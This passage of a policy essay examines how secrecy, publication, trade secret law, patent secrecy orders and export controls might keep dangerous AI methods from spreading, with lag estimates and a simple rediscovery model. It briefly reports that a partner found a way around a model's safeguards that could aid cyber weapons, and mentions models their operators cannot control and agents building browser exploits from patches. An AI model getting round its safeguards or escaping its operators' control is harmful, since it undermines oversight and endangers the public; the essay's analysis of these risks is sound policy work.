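Giving the NSA a first look raises a different problem, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it might want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. Soghoian said outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, points to an earlier breach of trust. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a government standard for generating cryptographic keys, and the standards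 agency later withdrew the algorithm.

Castro also argues that restrictions would leave consumers, businesses and the government less secure, because defenders need to find weaknesses before they can fix them. He prefers open research with responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a weakness to the people who can fix it before telling the public. Anthropic did something similar in November with a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. It showed its results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them, and the cryptographers found that the results did not threaten current online security.

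Responsible disclosure works best when a flaw can be fixed quickly. Replacing encryption across a government or a banking system takes years, and a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. If someone discovered a practical attack before then, they could warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but many operators would have nothing ready to install.

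## How AI methods are published, kept secret and rediscovered

How much time secrecy gives defenders depends on how soon someone else obtains the same method. For much of the past decade, AI methods spread almost immediately because researchers published them, often with code. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that large technology companies attracted academics by promising they could keep publishing, and that universities built on the results. The leading companies now withhold much more, including the code-breaking results of 2026, but their rivals still tend to catch up within months.

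### The retreat from open publication

In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. Google Research published several hundred AI studies from 2019. In 2023 the company changed its policy on releasing such work, partly because it was concerned that its papers had helped OpenAI, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Semafor reported that by early 2024 the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and sometimes to stop publishing.

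The best-documented change came at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, in an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publication. According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), the new process particularly affected papers that might reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. Holding back papers about weaknesses could make AI less safe, since outsiders rely on them to learn what can go wrong with a model.

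Nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of their methods they publish, because a withheld paper leaves no public record. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied which institutions write AI preprints, the papers that researchers post online before peer review. Their study therefore leaves out work that was never posted as a preprint. They found a continuing divide between institutions and suggested that the high cost of generative AI research may be changing who works together.

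An annual index from Stanford University (2025) offers indirect evidence. It scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, and the 2025 edition found a general decline. Of the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

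Most of this secrecy is commercial. Companies hide methods that would help their competitors, and these only partly overlap with the methods that would help someone cause severe harm. A company might publish a dangerous technique that has little market value but keep a harmless way to cut training costs secret for years.

### Open-weight models from China

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so its rankings probably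 overstate China's share of the whole market.

Anyone can see the model's architecture in the downloaded files, but the training data and training procedure stay hidden unless the developer describes them. Chinese developers often publish technical reports that describe at least some of this, though Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the main Chinese developers, ranked in the bottom half of the Stanford index.

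These reports also show how much of a strong model comes from other people's research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, and DeepSeek had developed only five of them. That count may overstate DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work more than other people's. If the leading laboratories had kept all their earlier methods secret, DeepSeek would have had far more to invent, but the laboratories cannot now make secret what they have already published.

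The supply of open models could shrink for financial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would face funding difficulties before other developers, possibly within the year, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later.

### Trade secret law and training methods

A company that stops publishing a method relies on trade secret law to protect it. The company alone decides how long to keep the secret, and it may use the method as widely as it likes without any official assessing its dangers.

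The reasonable secrecy measures that the law requires for a training method would normally include confidentiality agreements, limits on which employees can open the training code, and records of who copies files. They need not be perfect, so a company can still sue someone who gets past them.

Linwei Ding, then a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to evidence from his trial summarised in VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks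 before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Police arrested Ding in March 2024, almost two years after the uploads began, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On 20 August a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities in the network of the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus. Ding was still appealing then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company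 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case shows that the law can punish a careless thief who copies thousands of pages. It is weaker evidence that the law can punish someone who memorises a few key ideas, and a training method is often no more than that. The law can cover memorised secrets, but employees are allowed to take their general skill and experience to a new job, and a court would struggle to distinguish the secrets from general skill. For instance, a researcher who knows that an approach failed at one company can save the next one months of work without mentioning the failure to anyone.

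A company that sues a rival over trade secrets also has to link the rival to the theft or use of those secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets through employees OpenAI had hired. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to misappropriate its secrets, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI's rewritten complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The judge did not allow xAI to rewrite it again. Much of the evidence for such a claim is held by the rival, as it is when a patent owner suspects that someone is using a patented training method.

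The law also lets rivals invent the method themselves or reverse engineer it, which for AI could mean studying a model's answers or an open model's weights.

### How long rivals take to catch up

Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, are the best-known example. OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and that results improved as the model spent longer thinking. It kept the details secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model, R1, about ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Alibaba and Google released early versions of theirs before the end of the year. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the full version of R1, with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.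 *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

OpenAI's public lead in reasoning models lasted only about ten weeks, although the company must have had the method for some time before it released the o1 preview. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote after the full release of R1 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Once DeepSeek had published its paper, other laboratories no longer had to find the method themselves.

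Later estimates compare whole models instead of single methods. For each day of its study period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, its American counterpart, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a public index that combines several tests.

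| Comparison | Who measured it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Hacking skills, open models of January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
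| Hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking skills, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| General abilities, GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About 6 months |
| General abilities, GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 months |

The results for GLM-5.2 show how much the lag depends on the test. The model was 3.4 months behind on the public index and about six months behind in CAISI's assessment. On AISI's short hacking tasks it matched models four months older, but in simulated attacks on a whole network it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it tested fewer networks.

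These figures may understate the gap. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Interconnects finds closed models more robust than open ones with the same scores. AISI warns that its result may not hold for the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

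A gap between models is also not the same as how long a method stays exclusive. A follower may discover the method early but need months to train a model with it, in which case the gap overstates how long the method was exclusive. Or the follower may reach the same score in another way and never learn the method. Even so, the figures in the table are mostly between three and ten months, and none suggests that a leading developer can usually keep a capability to itself for years. DeepMind's six-month embargo is about as long as the typical lead, so competitors may have already caught up when a paper comes out.

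AISI calls this gap a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities appear in models without the same safeguards. This period ends permanently once someone releases the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Four routes to a rival

Developers who reimplement a method from a published paper skip the search for it and only have to do the engineering and training. Even an incomplete description can be enough. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that AI know-how seems to leak quickly and that researchers have replicated breakthroughs from little information. It concludes that governments might need to classify AI research in some extremely narrow and dangerous areas but should not make this their main way of regulating AI, partly because officials would struggle to know which ideas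 to restrict. OpenAI's short account of o1 illustrates the problem, because it contained no recipe but still revealed to competitors that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and was worth the money.

**Independent discovery.** Competing laboratories often try the same solutions because they read the same papers and face the same problems. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, separately found weaknesses in existing encryption. But secrecy makes discovery harder for outsiders. In the model of innovation in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), people who can see the best current solution improve it in small steps, while everyone else has to surpass a solution they cannot see. Secrecy should therefore delay the many small refinements that follow a breakthrough more than it delays a rival with a big idea of its own.

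**Staff moving between companies.** Researchers who change jobs bring years of experience to their new employer, including knowledge of what failed. Zeki Data, which tracks AI workers through public information, found that 25 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, as Nolan reports. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left within a day of each other, Shazeer for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic. California, where many of these companies work, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

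Stricter secrecy might also lead more researchers to leave. Departures from DeepMind increased at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive to scientists. The timing is weak evidence, since current and former employees also mentioned low morale, large cash offers and shares in competitors that had not yet gone public. But a company gains very little by keeping a paper secret for six months if the paper's main author leaves during that time.

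Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, passes on the capability but not the method. No secret has to leak, because the stronger model's owner sells its outputs to customers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation turns part of an expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem, and that it helps most with the costly last step from a strong model to a nearly leading one. It attributes China's lead in open models only partly to distillation, since Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power. Sequoia is an investment firm, and the essay offers its opinion about the market rather than measurements.

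American AI companies want the US government to regulate distillation by Chinese developers, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). Sequoia expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it. A developer can prevent it completely only by withholding the model from customers and giving up the income. Distillation also cannot reveal methods that leave no trace in a model's answers, such as a cheaper way to run training.

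These routes can overlap. R1 probably drew on both earlier papers and DeepSeek's own discoveries, and OpenAI also suspected distillation. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed, so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much longer a method would stay exclusive if a government closed just one route.

### Methods that need scarce compute or data

Knowing a method is sometimes useless without the computing power (compute) to apply it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less compute can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer methods of its own and takes longer to test the ones it hears about.

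*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites research which found that much of the measured progress in AI algorithms depends on scale, so the same method improves a large training run by a larger factor than a small one. A small group that steals a scale-dependent method gains little from it. The paper accepts that secret methods and private data could considerably slow developers behind the frontier, but argues that those developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remained shared across the field.

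Other methods have the opposite effect and let a small model do what only a large one could do before. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the contributions of scale, shared progress and developers' private techniques. It finds that private techniques matter less for the best models, where scale dominates, than for smaller and cheaper ones, where they contribute about as much as shared advances. This makes it harder to contain a dangerous capability, because the efficiency techniques that companies have managed to keep secret are also the ones that would spread the furthest after a leak, since so many people could afford to use them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of leading models within a year.

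Rediscovery also depends on how much compute a method takes to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It suggests that methods for the later stages, known as post-training, may take much less compute to develop, because those stages have usually used much less. The reinforcement learning behind o1 belongs to post-training, which may help explain why DeepSeek could match it so quickly. The study also warns that tight limits on compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it.

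Data can be an even firmer limit. A method for training a model on experimental results is of little use to someone who has neither the results nor a laboratory to produce them. If a dangerous capability depends on such data, guarding the data may protect the public for longer than hiding the method.

### AI research agents

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are making rediscovery cheaper. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test with the Firefox web browser, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes security repairs before users receive them in an update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 used these repairs to work out how to exploit the original flaws, and produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An agent might similarly reconstruct a training method from a vague announcement, though the result would be harder to check than a browser attack, which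 works or fails within seconds.

Agents have had more difficulty reproducing AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports success rates below 20 per cent for the best agents on tasks that require replicating a whole paper. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes a system that goes beyond replication and produces complete machine learning papers. Its developers submitted some of these papers to a workshop, where reviewers knew that a few submissions were AI-generated but not which ones.

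AI agents reduce the human work in each attempt to rediscover a method, but they cannot supply the chips for a very large training run. They should therefore speed up rediscovery most for methods that a developer can test with little compute. The leading laboratories also use agents, usually better ones, so their lead might stay the same even as each method stays exclusive for less time.

### A simple model of rediscovery

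Suppose *n* groups are looking for a withheld method, and each has the same constant discovery rate of *r* per year. The probability that one group has not found it after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). If the groups work independently, the probability that none has found it is e^(−*nrt*), and the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(*nr*) years. The table uses *r* = 0.5, so a single group would need two years on average.

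| Groups searching | Average wait for the first discovery | Chance that nobody finds it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 61% |
| 4 | 6 months | 14% |
| 10 | 0.2 years, or about ten weeks | 0.7% |

A rule that binds only some of the groups therefore achieves little. If five of the ten stop searching, the average wait rises from ten weeks to about five months. The wait would return to two years only if nine of the ten stopped.

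Each group still needs two years on average to find the method. A government worried about one hostile laboratory therefore has longer than the ten-week average wait for the first discovery, provided that whoever finds the method first keeps it secret. If three of the ten groups publish everything they find, the method becomes public after an average of 1/(3 × 0.5) years, or eight months, even if the other seven publish nothing.

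Leaks through departing staff or theft shorten the wait further. If they are also equally likely at any moment and happen at an average rate of *l* per year, the average wait until someone else has the method falls to 1/(*nr* + *l*). An average of one leak every two years halves the wait from two years to one when there is a single competitor, but hardly changes it when ten groups are searching.

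In the model, all groups are equally capable, start at the same time and can use the method as soon as they find it. A group that has searched for a year is also assumed to be no closer to finding it than on its first day. Real groups learn and pick up hints from their competitors' products, so *r* should rise over time. Better AI agents would also raise it, while a shortage of compute or data would lower it, perhaps to almost zero for a small group.

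The most doubtful assumption is that laboratories search independently. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that ten thousand researchers who converge on one paradigm do not explore ten thousand directions. If ten laboratories think so much alike that they amount to two independent searches, the average wait is a year instead of ten weeks. A method that departs from the dominant approach could stay hidden for a long time because researchers are looking elsewhere. One that follows naturally from that approach may occur to several laboratories within weeks, which would make *r* much higher than 0.5.

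*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the same problem for a whole country's AI programme. A follower starts six months behind, advances through its own research, and absorbs the leader's methods at a rate proportional to the gap between them. Suppose, to simplify, that both sides do research at a steady pace, and that without leaks the follower would fall four months further behind each year. If methods spread fast enough to close the gap at a rate of 100 per cent a year, the gap settles at four months. Better secrecy that halves this rate widens the gap to eight months, but the gap keeps growing indefinitely only if nothing leaks.

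## Could a secrecy order reach an AI method?

Rivals often match a new AI method within months, so a secrecy order could protect the public only if the government imposed it early and on the right people. For an order to keep a dangerous method out of the wrong hands, all of these premises would have to hold:

1. Someone files a US patent application that describes the method.
2. The officials who screen the application recognise the danger.
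3. The method is not already public.
4. The order binds everyone who knows the method.
5. Nobody else finds the method soon.
6. The order survives in court.
7. The government's own continued use of the method is acceptable.

An argument that depends on seven premises can be weak even if each one looks likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all seven held would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. The real odds are unknown, and some of the premises can hold in part. For example, a secrecy order still gains six months if a rival takes that long to find the method.

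Suppose a laboratory in California discovers a training method that makes a model much better at designing pathogens. The laboratory has published nothing. Forty of its employees, nine of them foreign nationals, know how the method works, as do two former employees who left for a competitor.

### Filing an application

The Californian laboratory has little reason to apply for a patent, since the patent would disclose its method and competitors could then use it undetected. If it keeps the method as a trade secret instead, there is no patent application to put under a secrecy order.

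A cautious laboratory might file a patent application to have its method kept secret, as Szilard did with the chain reaction. Under a secrecy order, its staff would face criminal penalties for disclosing the method, as well as a lawsuit from their employer. But filing would show the method to patent officials and perhaps several defence agencies, and the laboratory could not be sure of getting an order.

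Methods that AI systems discover raise a further problem, because US law requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that an AI system cannot be an inventor. The patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool and requires that a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. A researcher who designs a method and uses AI to test it can meet this standard. If the Californian laboratory's AI agents proposed the method and ran the experiments while the staff only approved the budget, probably nobody there conceived it.

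The patent office could still impose a secrecy order on such an application, but a laboratory that cannot get a valid patent has no commercial reason to file. As AI agents do more research on their own, fewer new methods are likely to pass through the patent office.

### Recognising the danger

If the laboratory does file, the screeners have to notice what the method can do. An application that mentioned pathogens would probably reach a defence agency. But patent lawyers like to describe inventions broadly, and a "method for improving predictions about biological sequences" sounds like drug research. The evidence of danger would be in the laboratory's tests of the trained model, which the application might not include, because an applicant has to explain how to carry out an invention but not how someone might misuse it.

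New secrecy orders on private inventors cover about one in 40,000 US patent applications, by Nestor's calculation. The rate might be low because few private inventions are dangerous or because screeners miss many that are. Outsiders cannot tell which, because a missed application looks like any other.

Even a warning from the inventor may not lead to a secrecy order. In *Farag v. DTRA*, a 2007 case that Nestor describes, an inventor had applied for a patent on a cheap, fast way to separate the uranium isotope used in bombs. He asked for a secrecy order, but the Defense and Energy departments refused. They may have thought his process would not work. The Californian laboratory could make a better case by sending its test results, but the agencies would still decide.

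### Publishing first and filing later

A secrecy order cannot make a public method secret again. An inventor can apply for a US patent up to a year after disclosing a method, so a screener may first see the method months after its inventor posted it online. Nestor's main objection to the 2013 patent reform is that it rewards early disclosure.

Suppose the Californian laboratory posts its method in March, a competitor independently posts the same method in June, and the laboratory applies for a patent in December. The laboratory can still get the patent, because its own post came before the competitor's. If it had stayed silent until December, the competitor's post would have counted as prior art and blocked the patent.

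Nestor's point about use and sales abroad is weaker. The old law already gave applicants a year to file after publication, and it did not count foreign use or sales against a US applicant.

Companies that also want patents in Europe or China still have to file before they publish, which gives American screeners a chance to review the invention before it becomes public. The European Patent Office, for example, excuses an earlier disclosure only in narrow cases, such as a breach of confidence within the six months before filing. Nestor replies that a safeguard should not depend on ideal applicants, since some people disclose an invention by accident and others do so for the advantage it gives them in the United States. The system also doesn't cover researchers who post a paper without applying for a patent.

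One reform would remove the grace period for inventions that could receive a secrecy order. Nestor thinks this would be fair only if the government published a usable version of its screening list, so that inventors knew the risk. Officials could object that an adversary might piece together a weakness from entries that look harmless individually. The reform would also do little about AI methods, because a paper describing a method would stay online even if the inventor lost the patent.

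Nestor suggests that a dangerous device described in a random online post is arguably less threatening than a patented one, which someone will probably market. For an AI method, the online post seems more likely to be the greater threat, since readers with enough computing power can try the method without waiting for anyone to sell it.

### People the order does not bind

In the example, the laboratory has published nothing, so an order could still come in time. The laboratory would tell its forty employees about the order, which would then bind them. But the two who left for a competitor might never hear about it, and they may already have explained the method to their new colleagues. If those colleagues don't know about the order either, they commit no crime by passing the method on.

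An order is also hard to enforce against someone who has left the country. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, estimate that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many are now citizens or permanent residents, but some will move abroad, and American prosecutors would need another government's help to reach them.

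A competitor could also discover the method independently, and the order would not stop it from using or publishing what it found. Past lags suggest rediscovery might take only months, though it could take longer if the method depended on experimental data that few groups have.

### Free speech

A secrecy order is a prior restraint because it forbids speech before it occurs. The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The government asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not overcome it. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

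In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat Stewart's phrase as the test a ban on publishing AI research would have to pass. They expect courts to uphold a ban only if there is hard evidence of danger. Both work for AI safety organisations and consider classifying AI research sound policy, which lends some credibility to their doubts about its legality.

Nestor points out that secrecy orders are in one way harder to defend than the ban on publishing the Pentagon Papers, which the Supreme Court rejected, because the papers came from the government's own files and a private invention never belonged to the government. But newspapers wanted to publish the papers during an intense political debate, and a technical description of an invention contributes much less to one. Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order. The act may therefore be constitutional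 as a whole, even if a particular inventor could show that it was unconstitutional in their case.

An AI method may take the form of code, and the main precedents are two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Export rules required him to get a licence. In 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, so it is not binding. The government then loosened the rules.

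The other case began when Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law (*Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*, 2001). In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It accepted that national security can outweigh protected speech, but only if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them.

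Courts have since upheld many restrictions on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer charged with illegally exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions. He argued that code is speech, but the court let the charge stand.

Lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech too. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and add that nobody discusses a model's parameters one by one. A Lawfare essay argues instead that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights and outputs may have some constitutional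 protection, but not that this rules out safety laws.

In October 2026 it was still unsettled whether model weights count as speech. That month, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) advised the government to build free speech protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for an answer. The question matters less for secrecy orders. An order on the Californian method would cover the explanation in a patent application, which people wrote for other people to read. That explanation is much more clearly speech than a file of numbers is, although Mark and Scher think courts may protect commercial research less than academic work.

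**Getting into court.** Nestor found only two relevant lawsuits that raised the free speech argument. In one, the inventor never identified a secrecy order. In the other, the Damnjanovics challenged an order on their system for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government had already lifted the order, so the court held that the harm was in the past and refused to hear the claim. An inventor who sues while an order is in force avoids that problem, but may be unable to use secret evidence.

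An inventor also cannot easily sue before an order exists. Farag, the uranium inventor, went to court to force the government to impose one. The judge decided that he lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, because the threat from someone reading his application was "too remote and generalized". The judge was deciding whether Farag himself had suffered a harm, not whether a defence agency could reasonably fear publication, so Nestor reads too much into this remark in thinking that it brings all secrecy orders into question.

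Secrecy orders have survived mainly because courts have not ruled on them. A large AI company could afford a better legal challenge than most inventors, but it might prefer to cooperate. An employee or academic co-author who wanted to publish would be more likely to challenge an order.

If the Californian order reached a judge, the government would probably rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for designated terrorist groups, even though the challengers wanted to teach two of the groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would apply well to AI that helps people make biological weapons, and less well to more abstract dangers such as losing control of an AI system.

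The government could add that its order was narrow. It would cover a single invention, expire after a year unless an agency renewed it, and give the inventor a right to seek compensation. The public can debate the risk of engineered pathogens without instructions for training a model to design them. The judge in the *Progressive* case reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb. The laboratory's own tests would also strengthen the government's case, because a measured jump in a model's skill is better evidence than a forecast.

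These are good arguments, but *Holder* does not fully support them. It concerned direct help to known terrorist groups, and the law left people free to speak independently. A researcher who publishes a paper speaks to everyone. Someone would also have to train a model with the published method and then make the pathogen in a laboratory, so a judge might not consider the damage "direct" or "immediate".

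### The government's own use

A secrecy order would keep the dangerous method from the public but not from the government. Defence agencies would read the application, and the Invention Secrecy Act provides compensation for government use of the inventions it covers, which implies that some will be used. The Act sets no safety conditions on that use. Under the mildest type of order, the laboratory could also keep using the method.

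That may be acceptable if the main fear is that terrorists will get the method, and government scientists might use it to prepare vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids the United States to develop biological weapons but allows defensive research. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a secret programme was defensive, and a rival government that assumed it wasn't might start its own weapons programme. Critics of the NSA's proposals on code-breaking have a similar worry, because the agency both protects systems and breaks into them.

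If the danger is an accident or a model that its operators cannot control, secrecy could increase the risk. Fewer independent experts could check the work, and the people most at risk would not know about it.

### US export controls

Export controls do not depend on a patent application. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

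The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department had reversed its ban on Fable 5 by the start of July. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as a response. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, which could therefore have affected only the timing or marketing of the release.

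The department did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The Act allows the department to tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

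This power could apply to the Californian method even if the laboratory never filed for a patent. The export rules cover both controlled items and the information needed to develop or use them. They also treat giving controlled information to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department might therefore forbid the laboratory from sharing the method with any of its nine foreign employees who are not permanent residents. It would first have to show that the rules cover the method, which is uncertain because a way to train a model relates only indirectly to a pathogen.

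The government's power over models themselves is also unsettled. The Biden administration briefly put some model weights on the export control list, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind that rule. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). That rule may limit who can run a large training method, but it does not stop anyone from learning how the method works.

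The main gap in these controls is published research. Unlike a secrecy order, which forbids publication, the export regulations generally do not apply to information that is already public, or to the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. A company could therefore publish a controlled method without a licence, even if explaining it privately to a foreign colleague would break the law.

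Published weights have benefited from a similar exemption. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, reports that law firms and policy analysts have been pointing this out since January 2025 without finding a workable solution. One obstacle is free speech. Another, according to the NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, is that the risks from open weights would remain if other capable countries did not restrict them too. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help at certain chokepoints, but developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

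### China's draft controls

An American secrecy order has almost no practical effect on a laboratory in China, but China's own export controls could have one. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

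These controls would apply to listed technologies that a company holds as trade secrets, even if it has not sought a patent. Until a final list takes effect, companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

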